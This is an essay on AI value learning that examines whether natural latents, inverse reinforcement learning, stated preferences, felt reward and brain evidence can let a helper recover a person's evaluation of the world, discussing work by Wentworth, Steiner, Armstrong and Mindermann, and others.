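Shared observables similarly determine how two agents' natural latents correspond. In the exact case, both latents are functions of X₁, so each x₁ pairs a value of one with a value of the other. If Alice's latent is the season and Bob's is a variable with states numbered 1 to 4, then on a short day with bare trees, hers is "winter" and his is, say, state 3. Only one of the 24 ways to match seasons to states fits all such days. Bob still has to learn Alice's names for the seasons, but three labelled days from different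 seasons are enough, since the fourth label follows by elimination.

Nothing similar fixes the evaluation. A strict ranking is itself a relation among states, so Newman's argument applies directly. If Bob knows only that Alice ranks four states from best to worst, he knows only that there are four states. The days that determine which state she calls "winter" look the same whether she loves winter or hates it. If anything can fill the role of X₁ for u, it is evidence about Alice, such as her choices.

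### Which latents matter

Alice will not care about most of the latents Bob can recover. A gas has a temperature whether or not anyone is in it, and many natural latents are things no one has ever had feelings about.

If 1,000 latents are available and Alice cares about 20 of them, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible selections. Answers to 138 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify hers, so she could finish in an afternoon if she always knew the answer. But she may never have considered whether some of these latents matter to her.

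Bob might try to guess what a stranger values from how much of the world each latent covers. This is a poor guide to what she loves, even though latents that cover more of the world affect more people and more decisions. It is a reasonable guide to what she will have a word for. The average temperature of the oceans covers far more of the world than a child's temperature does, but a parent worries more about the child's temperature.

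A more ambitious idea is to avoid the selection altogether by inferring Alice's values directly. Alice is part of the world, so Bob's model presumably includes a model of her. Her values might be another latent in it, which he could infer from different stretches of her behaviour. The argument about the twins shows that he can't get u by recovering the *inputs* to u. He might still recover u itself, since the twins would behave differently.

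Some alignment researchers have hoped that "human values" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept so easy to learn and so widely useful that nearly any capable mind would have it. Natural latents are an attempt to make the idea of a natural abstraction mathematically precise. If human values were such a concept, a trained system would already contain it, and designers would only have to locate it and make it the system's goal.

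Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argues that this plan could fail because there are too many natural abstractions. People talk about people in many ways, using different basic concepts in different settings, and more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If none of them is natural, the plan fails. But if one is, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even form a continuum. The designers would then have to pick the right concept from many similar ones, which would require much more careful examples and a stricter test of success. On his account, the structure of the world still rules out most candidate concepts, but fewer than the plan requires.

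*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a published reply that describes itself as unconfident, proposes that some of the candidates are more natural than others. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning methods favour it and the simpler it is in efficient representations of the world. We should then expect AI systems to use the most natural version. The reply defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to optimise. It suggests, as a guess, that the most natural abstraction is "the minimal latents of ideal values", which are distinct from the ideal values themselves. It concludes that having many abstractions is a smaller obstacle than Steiner supposed.

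One commenter said that this seemed to concede the point, because it looked like an obstacle if the values we want a system to optimise are not the ones it would naturally learn. A defender of the minimal model replied that it captures what the various models of human values have in common. When asked what anyone could use such a model for, the defender said that it would be existentially safe as a target for optimisation, but gave no argument for this.

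The reply is right that designers who must search among candidates should begin with those that are easiest to learn. But how easy something is to learn depends on the learner, and by the reply's own guess, ease of learning doesn't favour the values people would want a system to have. It is also unclear what the minimal latents of a set of values are. If they are the variables the values depend on, a system that has them still lacks a ranking. If they are whatever all the models of human values agree on, they may leave out every question on which the models differ, which are the questions Steiner thought designers would need help with. In either case, the latents describe people in general, but Bob wants to help Alice in particular.

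### How the latents trade off

Suppose Bob has learned that Alice cares about exactly 20 binary latents, and which value of each she prefers. He still can't decide for her when improving one would make another worse.

Twenty latents with two values each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. If Alice's evaluation could give any worth to any joint state, Bob would have to learn about a million separate numbers. At one a second, she would need 12 days without sleep to tell him. But suppose her evaluation is *additive*, meaning that each latent contributes a fixed amount whatever the others are doing:

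u = w₁Λ₁ + w₂Λ₂ + … + w₂₀Λ₂₀

Here each Λᵢ is 1 if things are as Alice prefers and 0 if they aren't. Bob has only 20 weights to learn, or strictly 19, because multiplying them all by the same positive number wouldn't change her choices.

Much of this is due to recovery. Nobody could write Alice's evaluation as a sum over the pixels in a photograph of her brother, because what one pixel indicates about his health depends on all the others. But his health can have a worth of its own.

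Bob has to recover the 20 latents one at a time, because a variable that carries the same information about the joint state may divide it up differently. The second evaluation in the table is additive, with health adding 2 and wealth adding 1. Bob's model could have one variable for whether the brother is healthy and another for whether his health and wealth *match*, meaning that he is either healthy and rich or ill and poor. Together, these two variables are isomorphic to Alice's pair and determine the same four states. But a match adds 1 if the brother is healthy and subtracts 1 if he is ill, so the evaluation is not additive in Bob's variables. Bob avoids this problem if each of Alice's latents is natural over its own pair of observables, because the isomorphism theorem then applies to each latent separately.

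Bacchus and Grove show that u is additive exactly when Alice cares only about the probability of each latent taking each value, and not about how the latents are correlated. One can test this with two gambles. In the first, the brother is equally likely to end up healthy and rich or ill and poor. In the second, he is equally likely to be in any of the four states. Both give him an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth. On the first evaluation in the table, the gambles are worth 2.5 and 2, so anyone with that evaluation prefers health and wealth to come together, and the evaluation isn't additive. On the second evaluation, both gambles are worth 1.5.

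An evaluation need not be additive even when the direction of every preference is constant. In the first evaluation, Alice prefers her brother to be healthy whether he is rich or poor, and to be rich whether he is healthy or ill. But if h and w are 1 for health and wealth and 0 otherwise, the evaluation is u = 2h + w + 2hw, where the last term is the extra value of having both. With more latents, every combination can have such a term, so the number of terms can grow exponentially even if the preference directions never change.

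Probabilistic independence doesn't justify splitting Alice's evaluation into separate terms either. Whether a concert goes ahead may be independent of whether Alice is well enough to attend, yet each is worth little to her without the other. The mediation condition on natural latents applies to Alice's probabilities, not her evaluation. It makes parts of the world independent given the latent, but the value she places on one part can still depend on another.

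According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), additive evaluations are the usual choice in practical applications because they are easy to assess. This convenience for analysts is not evidence that the people they interview have additive preferences.

If additivity fails, Bob may still not need a model that allows every interaction. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes a family of models, proposed by Fishburn in 1967, in which the evaluation is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of latents, and the groups can overlap. If Alice's 20 latents interact only in pairs, Bob needs 20 numbers for the single latents and 190 for the pairs, or 210 in total. That is a lot to ask of her in conversation, but far fewer than a million. But he needs some reason to think that the latents don't interact in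 larger groups, and recovering them doesn't give him one.

Even if Alice's evaluation is additive, Bob can't find the weights by asking about one latent at a time. Temperature has many values, so he could ask whether she would prefer a room at 18 °C for certain or a gamble between 21 °C and 10 °C. Enough such questions would tell him how the worth of a room rises with its temperature, but not how much warmth she would give up for quiet. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) makes the general point that questions about a single attribute place its values on a separate scale, and that converting all the scales to common units requires questions about whole outcomes. If a latent has two values, asking about it alone reveals only which value she prefers, which Bob already knows.

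The whole outcomes can be simple. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* uses two for each attribute, each differing from a fixed reference outcome only in that attribute. For Alice's 20 latents, that makes at most 40 outcomes. Wentworth thinks people never evaluate the world as a whole and only compare options that differ in simple ways, and this method suits such people. But Bob still has to get all 20 weights from Alice.

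### The same food and different tastes

Two friends may have practically the same concept of blue cheese. Both can recognise it by sight or smell, tell when it has gone off, and guess which shops sell it, and neither misunderstands the other's use of the word. Yet one would happily eat it every day, while the other can't stand the smell.

In cases like this, both friends may often value the same thing, enjoying their food, and differ only in whether the cheese gives them pleasure. The latent that matters is then how each of them responds to the cheese, and Bob won't find that in the concept they share. But two people can also enjoy the cheese equally and disagree about whether the pleasure is worth the risk to their hearts. A host who knows exactly what both friends mean by "blue cheese" still has to ask them whether they want any, or notice what they leave on their plates.

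## Evidence that could settle how a person evaluates the latents

Suppose Bob has recovered all of Alice's latents and knows what she believes about them, so that he is missing only her evaluation, u. He can use what she says and what she does as evidence. He might also learn something from how things feel to her, or from the way her brain produces decisions.

### Choices and the people one never meets

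Alice's choices would be easiest to interpret if she always picked the action with the highest expected worth. But even then, as Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem*, they would reveal nothing about how she values variables that her choices don't influence. Let M stand for all such variables, including the happiness of a stranger she will never meet, and add any function h(M) to her evaluation. For every action a,

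E[u(Λ) + h(M) | do(A = a)] = E[u(Λ) | do(A = a)] + E[h(M)]

The last term is the same whatever Alice does, so it doesn't affect her choice. The added function could double her concern for the stranger, cancel it or turn it into ill will, and she would still behave the same way.

Bob could try to give Alice choices that affect the stranger, for instance by offering to improve the stranger's life if Alice gives up a pound. But he can do this for only a few of the things she might care about. Some theorems in decision theory derive a unique utility function from choices, but Demski notes in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* that they require far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, requires the agent's preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion assignments. Many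 would be nonsensical, such as one in which Alice's brother recovers from an illness only if it rains in Peru.

### Planners and rewards

Real people don't always pick the best action, which adds a second unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* R says how good things are for her, and so plays the part of u. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

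p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows her whole policy and can therefore predict everything she will do. But he still can't work out her reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy.

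Alice can sit in a warm room or a cold one, and she always goes to the warm one. Bob has recovered temperature as a latent, and he knows that she knows which room is warm.

| How Alice plans | Worth of the warm room | Worth of the cold room | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best room | 1 | 0 | Warm |
| Picks the worst room | 0 | 1 | Warm |
| Goes to the warm room out of habit | Anything | Anything | Warm |

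Knowing the latent does remove one source of confusion. If Alice had mixed up the doors and walked into the cold room, Bob would not conclude that she likes the cold. But all three rows of the table refer to the same latent and the same beliefs, so recovering them more accurately won't help him choose between the rows.

Watching Alice in more rooms won't settle how she evaluates the latents either. Suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and let −p be the planner that produces from R the policy p would produce from −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So if a planner and a reward function together fit everything Alice does, the same pair with both signs reversed fits equally well.

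Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation of Alice's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some silly explanations are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. On this account, Alice is perfectly rational and wants only to do what she does. The sign-reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

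These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0, which would make it easily the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is.

Bob could rule out a wholesale reversal, as in the second row of the table, by assuming that people do better than chance by their own standards. That assumption seems safe, but Bob can't derive it from Alice's behaviour, because even someone who could predict everything she does would still need to assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. People often agree about what a third person wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Armstrong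 and Mindermann hope that a small set of them would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

However, assuming that people usually do better than chance doesn't identify which of their choices are mistakes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, holding five treats and two treats, and receives the tray she did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand the rule. If Bob went by their choices alone, he would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. In another experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. To work out how much one of these people valued the chocolate, Bob would have to know how much the digits had affected the offer.

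A helper who doesn't know a person's reward function can serve them badly. Suppose Bob must either heat or cool a room for Alice, and that her preferred temperature is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If he tosses a coin, she loses half a point on average whichever she prefers. Under any other rule, she would lose more on average if she had one of the two preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a helper who knows nothing about the reward function does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

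### What choices reveal once the planner is fixed

Most methods for learning rewards from behaviour assume a planner. They usually model the person's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. For Bob, the states could be those of the latents he has recovered.

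*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data would reveal about the reward under several planners. If Alice always acts optimally, Bob learns which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. If she is *Boltzmann-rational*, she chooses better actions more often, but not always, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward function don't change her behaviour.

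The first, *potential shaping*, adds reward when she enters a state and subtracts reward when she leaves it. With γ = 0.9, Bob's model could add 4.5 when she enters a café and subtract 5 when she leaves at the next step. Discounted to the moment she enters, the subtraction is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel. Bob would be wrong about how much she enjoys the café, but this error is mostly harmless for a helper because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment.

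The second kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Alice's bus is equally likely to be early or late. Rewards of 3 for early and 1 for late have the same average as 1 for early and 3 for late, so she would catch the same bus under both. But if Bob can make the bus always early, he needs to know which rewards are right. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can give any answer for actions whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one. This problem disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, not on the result. The ambiguity wouldn't matter if Bob only did what Alice already does, but he is useful to her partly because he can do things she can't.

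*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how observing a person in more than one environment can help identify her rewards. The paper uses a planner similar to the Boltzmann one, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping her choices random, and assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, an observer has 40 rewards to find. The frequencies of the 4 actions in a state must add up to 1, so her behaviour in one environment gives only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

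The gap arises because a choice reflects both the immediate reward and whatever the action leads to. If Alice attends an evening class that leads to a certificate, she may enjoy the class or want the job the certificate would get her. If she moves to a town where employers ignore the certificate and still attends the class every week, she probably enjoys it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two sufficiently different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect any decision, so Bob doesn't need to know it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that observing policies can never determine this constant.

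The theorem requires Bob to know that Alice uses this planner, how large her bonus for randomness is, her exact policy in both environments, and the probabilities that govern each. Her reward function must also be the same in both. Two people with different discount factors would meet this condition only if they valued everything alike, and the friends who disagree about blue cheese don't. If Alice moves between environments, Bob has to assume that the move didn't change her values. Cao and colleagues also note that behaviour gives no information about the rewards of states the agent can never reach, so Bob still can't learn how Alice values the stranger she will never meet.

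A learner who could choose the environments would need few of them. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds roughly a fixed number of environments. This result assumes the learner can watch the agent in any environment, but the paper also gives a method for learners with less freedom. Neither version rules out the sign-reversed explanation, because the planner −p with the reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with R in every environment.

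### What people say

An advantage of statements over choices is that Alice can tell Bob she cares about the stranger even if nothing she does will ever affect the stranger. But speaking is also an action, so Bob again has to assume a planner, this time one that connects her evaluation to her words. For example, Alice may say that she cares about strangers because it is polite to say so.

A common way to collect statements is to show someone two courses of events and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues analyse several versions of this. If Alice always answers correctly, Bob learns a ranking, but a ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, as the brother's job and venture showed. If she makes mistakes in a particular way, Bob learns more. In the Boltzmann model with the parameter set to 1, the probability that she prefers course 2 to course 1 is

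exp(G₂) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two courses. She picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if the gap is 3. Bob can therefore work out the gap from how often she errs, if he can ask the same question many times.

How useful mistakes are as evidence depends on their exact form. If Alice gives more wrong answers late in the evening because she is tired, Bob will think that the options she saw late were closer in value than they are. Asking about gambles is more reliable. If her choices between gambles are consistent, they determine the worth of each course of events, apart from the zero and the unit of the scale. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real human data are unlikely to fit any of these models perfectly.

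People's accounts of their own values are also less stable than the models require. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these accounts change even with the order of the questions. They also describe an experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which participants disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Bob could accept Alice's own view of which of her choices are mistakes, but she might have given a different view if he had asked his questions in a different order.

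### Inferring values from other values

Bob will never be able to ask about everything. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*, and argues that it is easier than it looks. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We can infer this without seeing how the cousin reacts to scorpions, because people value their health and believe that scorpions can harm them.

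On this account, many of our values are instrumental, meaning that we value one thing because we expect it to bring about or prevent another. De Font-Reaulx writes the worth of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the *intrinsic* value of o, the value it has for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own model of the world. For example, suppose Alice thinks a vaccination would lower her chance of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she also dislikes needles, with r = −2, then being vaccinated is worth −2 + 6 = 4 to her.

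A utility function that assigned 4 to vaccination would omit why Alice values it. A helper who thought she enjoyed being vaccinated might arrange more injections after she became immune. Bob can see from the formula that the value of vaccination falls to −2 once it no longer protects her.

Recovering Alice's latents helps most with finding u here, because the formula requires her beliefs about what leads to what, and Bob has those beliefs in terms he can use. If he also knew a few of her intrinsic values, he could work out what she would think of thousands of outcomes that have never come up, including new technologies and new kinds of disaster.

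But the intrinsic values still have to be inferred. If Alice chooses the injection, Bob learns that r plus 0.06 times the badness of flu is positive. This is consistent with her minding needles a little and flu a lot, or minding neither very much. De Font-Reaulx also infers values from actions by assuming that people act to get what they want, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that this sort of assumption about planners can't be derived from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx's paper also leaves open whether to serve values that rest on a false belief, such as those of a smoker who thinks that smoking is harmless.

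The scorpion is also a different problem from Wentworth's stranger. With Macron's cousin, the question is what someone we have never met wants for themselves, whereas Wentworth asks how much Alice cares about people she will never meet. If she values everyone's happiness equally and for its own sake, her treatment of the people around her may suggest this, but it fits equally well with caring only about people she might meet. The instrumental structure doesn't help here, since the stranger's happiness doesn't lead to anything else she wants.

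Bob could also use statistics, as Spotify does when it predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from that person's listening history and other users' habits. De Font-Reaulx accepts that this works for music but doubts that it will extend to everything people care about, because many situations are personal and new ones have no precedents. Language models may do better because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people explain why they want things. But a model can predict Alice's past answers for the wrong reason, and *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences.

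For instance, suppose Alice has always preferred candid letters to flattering ones, and the candid letters happened to be shorter. A model that had learned that she likes short letters would predict her preferences correctly until she received a long, candid one. Testing on cases that separate candour from length would expose this error, and a model that passed would help Bob in everyday matters. But it still wouldn't give him u, because even an observer who predicts Alice's behaviour perfectly, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, cannot tell her evaluation from its opposite. If the model predicts what she will *say* about an unfamiliar case, the prediction also includes the effects of any politeness, confusion or haste on her answer.

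### Felt reward as evidence

People seem to be unsure of their own values and to learn about them. Someone may think she wants to live in the country, try it and find that she doesn't. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell ask what evidence people learn from, since facts about the outside world don't by themselves settle what to want. They propose that the evidence is the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, and that people update their beliefs about their values much as they update other beliefs.

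Their example is a man who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. He then hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When someone tells him that they are very healthy, he raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that he has a built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth. He would have felt disgust whether or not he valued the dish, so he partly discounts it.

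Statisticians call the last step *explaining away*. Suppose he starts out 50 per cent confident that he values escamoles, and that his values would produce disgust 20 per cent of the time if he does value them and 80 per cent if he doesn't. After feeling disgust, he should be 20 per cent confident. But if he also has an aversion that would produce disgust 90 per cent of the time by itself, the chance of disgust is 92 per cent if he values the dish and 98 per cent if he doesn't. His confidence should then fall only to about 48 per cent.

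If this is right, Bob could treat Alice's values as a latent and her rewards as the observables. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare such a latent to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but whom readers can learn about because so many books and films are consistent with a single boy. On their view, a person's values are likewise real to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly accounts for her many reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim. If her signals don't compress in this way, her beliefs about her values don't refer to anything.

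One commenter objected that the proposal ends up equating value with reward. Rats normally dislike very salty water but come to like it when their bodies are short of salt. The commenter thought it more insightful to say that the rats valued a stable body chemistry throughout. The reply was that the proposal allows this, because if one unchanging value explains both reactions more compactly than two different values, it is the rat's value.

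A harder objection to answer concerns the follow-up's treatment of the rush from a drug as interference, like a fault in a television that turns half the screen blue. A commenter pointed out that some people say they love the drug and mean it. Whether someone regards the rush as part of what she wants or as an intrusion may depend on how she feels about being a drug user, which may in turn depend on her friends. A third commenter described a child who learns from hard-working peers to feel good about dutiful work, but who would have learned to love puzzles with different parents. It isn't clear whether the peers changed the child's values or distorted the evidence about them.

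These cases show that Bob needs to know how values produce rewards, and which rewards have some other cause. The man who discounts his disgust makes assumptions about this when he decides that the aversion is not part of his values. Such assumptions connect values to rewards, as a planner connects values to choices. If Bob assumed that pleasure was a sign of what is bad for Alice, he could fit her reward signals equally well with her values reversed. It is far more natural to assume that pleasure usually indicates what a person values, but Wentworth and Lorell still need that assumption to get from "is" to "ought" using rewards.

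### The brain's own workings

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour, and two planners that always produce the same behaviour may work quite differently. In an appendix, they describe a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets if it is above one half. Or she may be attracted to him and want him to win a large pot, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and bets if it is below one half. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but examining her decision procedure would distinguish them.

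This works only if we know what the variables in the procedure stand for. The programs in the appendix have helpful variable names, but a brain has no such labels. Recovering Alice's latents may provide some labels. If Bob can show that certain activity in her brain carries the same distinctions as the room's temperature, he can label that activity. He would then need to find the activity that represents how good the temperature is.

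Several of the brain's processes and representations may be candidates for a person's values. Sotala cites evidence that "wanting" and "liking" depend on distinct processes in the brain, and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain stores their worth at least partly in the good or bad feelings attached to them. This suggestion favours liking over wanting, on the grounds that wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but Sotala calls it a preliminary conjecture. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz considers two further candidates, the brain's estimates of how much reward an action will bring and its representations of how rewarding an outcome is in itself, and argues that identifying a person's values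 with either would be incomplete.

Evidence from the brain could still rule out many silly explanations. If Alice's brain compares options and selects the one with the strongest "liking" signal, it would be perverse to say that she is trying to get what she likes least. But if she craves a cigarette that she knows she won't enjoy, Bob could measure both the craving signal and the "liking" signal precisely and would still have to decide which to count as her evaluation.

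## Whether the things people value are natural latents

So far, Bob could recover every latent Alice cared about. The theorems guarantee this only when her latents meet the natural latent conditions, and it isn't obvious that friendships, heirlooms or fairness do.

### When a natural latent exists

When a latent is redundant, the functions that compute it from X₁ and from X₂ always agree. Wentworth and Lorell call this agreement a *deterministic constraint* between the observables. Mediation also requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the value the two functions share. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

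For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two second-hand copies of the same novel, each with its own stains and folded corners. A reader can learn the text from either copy, so the text is a deterministic constraint. Once she knows the text, a coffee stain in one copy doesn't help her predict the stains in the other. The text is therefore a natural latent over the two copies, and the stains are not.

Bob can recover any natural latent Alice values, and any function of one, such as whether the novel ends happily. Theorem 1 requires only that Alice's latent be redundant, as long as Bob's latent mediates. The test for each thing she values is therefore whether each of two separate observables would determine it on its own.

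### One shared bit and one private bit

Let N and I be independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1. The first observable shows both tosses, and the second shows only N:

X₁ = (N, I) and X₂ = N

There are three obvious candidates for a natural latent.

| Latent | Doubt about it after seeing X₁ | Doubt about it after seeing X₂ | What X₁ and X₂ still share once it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
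| I | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| N and I together | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only N has zeros in every column, so only N is a natural latent. I is an *idiosyncratic feature*, one that may matter to Alice but fails the conditions. Since H(I | X₂) = 1 bit, someone who sees only X₂ knows nothing about I.

Suppose Alice's evaluation is u = N + 10·I. The best world is worth 11 to her and the worst is worth 0. If Bob recovers N perfectly but learns nothing about I, he can account for only 1 of those 11 units. N explains only about 1 per cent of the variance in how much she values different worlds.

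Bob could harm Alice by acting on this knowledge alone. Suppose N is 0, and he can change it to 1 by an action that also sets I to 0. As far as he can tell, the action gains Alice 1 unit. But the world was worth 5 to her on average before he acted, and it is worth 1 afterwards. If the value of I was 1 before he acted, she has lost 9.

The weight of 10 is arbitrary. If Alice's weight on I were 0.01, Bob could ignore I and lose almost nothing. But the natural latent conditions don't limit how much she can care about a feature that fails them.

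Wentworth and Lorell illustrate natural latents with an example that has much the same structure. Alice draws green and purple lines. She gives Bob a copy of only the green ones, and he adds his own purple lines. Carol watches Alice draw and wants to predict Bob's picture. She should remember the green lines and forget Alice's purple ones, which give her no information about what Bob will draw.

But if some of Alice's purple lines form a sketch of Carol's late dog, Carol may care about them more than about anything in Bob's picture. A mind that keeps only what helps it predict other things will tend to keep N and discard I.

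### What a finer model contains

Bob's model may be more detailed than prediction requires. If he uses X₁ itself as his latent, his model contains I, but he still has to find it. X₁ has four possible states, which can be divided into two groups in seven ways. One of these divisions is N, another is I, and a third is whether N and I match. The natural latent conditions pick out N, but nothing in Bob's probabilities indicates that I is the variable that matters to Alice.

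With seven candidates, Bob can just ask her. But if X₁ consisted of 20 bits, the number of possible divisions would have more than 300,000 digits. Natural latents may explain how babies learn a word from a handful of examples, by supplying a short list of possible meanings. If I isn't on that list, a few examples may not be enough to convey it.

Wentworth had made a related point in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values and could predict whatever they do. But before a machine could pursue those values, someone would have to specify where in the simulation they are, which isn't necessary for prediction. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest could predict what the forest does without anyone specifying where the trees are.

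Alice can describe I in words, which gives her an advantage over someone who can only point at examples. If her words refer to things Bob can recover, he may be able to work out what she means. Her description might also lead him to other observables over which I *is* natural.

### A keepsake and a missing person

A feature can be natural over one pair of observables but not over another. For example, if two pistons full of gas push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but can keep different temperatures. Pressure is natural across the two pistons, while each temperature is natural only within its own piston.

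In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the host imagines a house with two directional antennas. One broadcasts an episode of *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth replies that the episode is a natural abstraction within the cone of air the first antenna reaches. Someone standing elsewhere would have no trace of it.

The private bit works the same way. If there is a third observable, X₃ = I, then I is natural over X₁ and X₃, and N is not. There is no natural latent over all three observables, because they depend on one another but no single bit appears in all of them. So whether Bob can recover an idiosyncratic feature depends on whether it also appears in a second observable.

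Suppose Alice has the copy of a novel that her mother used to read to her, and she wouldn't exchange it for a new one. If the two observables are her copy and one from a shop, the text is a natural latent, but the history of her copy isn't, because it can't be recovered from the shop's copy. But if her mother's notes fill the margins and her brother remembers bringing the book from their mother's house, either the book or his memory would be enough to tell whose copy it was. Its history is then close to redundant over those two observables.

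A clean copy that nobody else remembers is a harder case. Its history is now recorded only in Alice's memory, and one trace isn't enough for redundancy. If someone secretly replaced the book with a perfect replica, examining it wouldn't reveal the swap either. Wentworth and Lorell explain what makes a wooden chair a single object partly by its geometry, which one can observe at any time. But a perfect replica has the same geometry as the original, so one can't use this latent to tell them apart.

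Someone who had followed both books from moment to moment would know which was which. The theorems require only that Bob and Alice assign the same probabilities to those past observables and that his latent explain the dependence between them. Bob doesn't need to have seen them. He can therefore share Alice's concept of "my mother's copy" without ever being able to find out which book it is.

Suppose that Alice's uncle disappears on a solo voyage, and that she wants above all for him to be alive. She can't tell whether he is, because her phone is silent either way. But if he is alive, anyone near him could tell from his pulse, his breathing or his voice alone. Choosing observables near him instead of near her therefore restores redundancy, and Bob knows enough about living people to agree with Alice on how those observables behave. Bob also has to know which of about eight billion people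 she means, but 33 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify her uncle, and a name and a photograph are usually enough too.

If Alice's uncle has died at sea, she may care a great deal about whether he suffered. In AXRP, Wentworth describes the telephone theorem, according to which information stays relevant over a long distance only if it is conserved almost perfectly along the way, and noise wipes out the rest. A year later, the sea will be much the same whether her uncle drowned at once or drifted for a week. Two observers in the boat could each have known whether he suffered, but perhaps no pair of observables available now is enough to settle the question.

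Many of the particular things people love are therefore natural latents under other choices of observables. But if any two traces can serve as the observables, an enormous number of features are natural over *some* pair, and naturalness narrows Bob's search much less. For example, Alice could make almost any fact redundant by writing it down and photocopying the page.

### Inputs to values and values themselves

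The claim that human values are natural abstractions can mean that the inputs to people's evaluations are natural abstractions, or that the evaluations themselves are. Wentworth is much more confident that the inputs are.

He argues in AXRP that because people care about pants and trees rather than quantum fields, a good account of abstraction would greatly reduce the number of candidate values. That is right, but a variable can be high-level without being redundant. A keepsake's history, for example, is high-level but can still fail the conditions for a natural latent. The pants in his example were his own, and who owns a pair of pants depends partly on their history.

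He also argues that an agent can affect distant things only through the information that reaches those things. Since most of the world is far away from any given agent, he concludes that most possible goals depend mainly on natural abstractions. This is a good argument about the average goal, but it is less helpful for Alice, because many of the things she loves are nearby, in her house.

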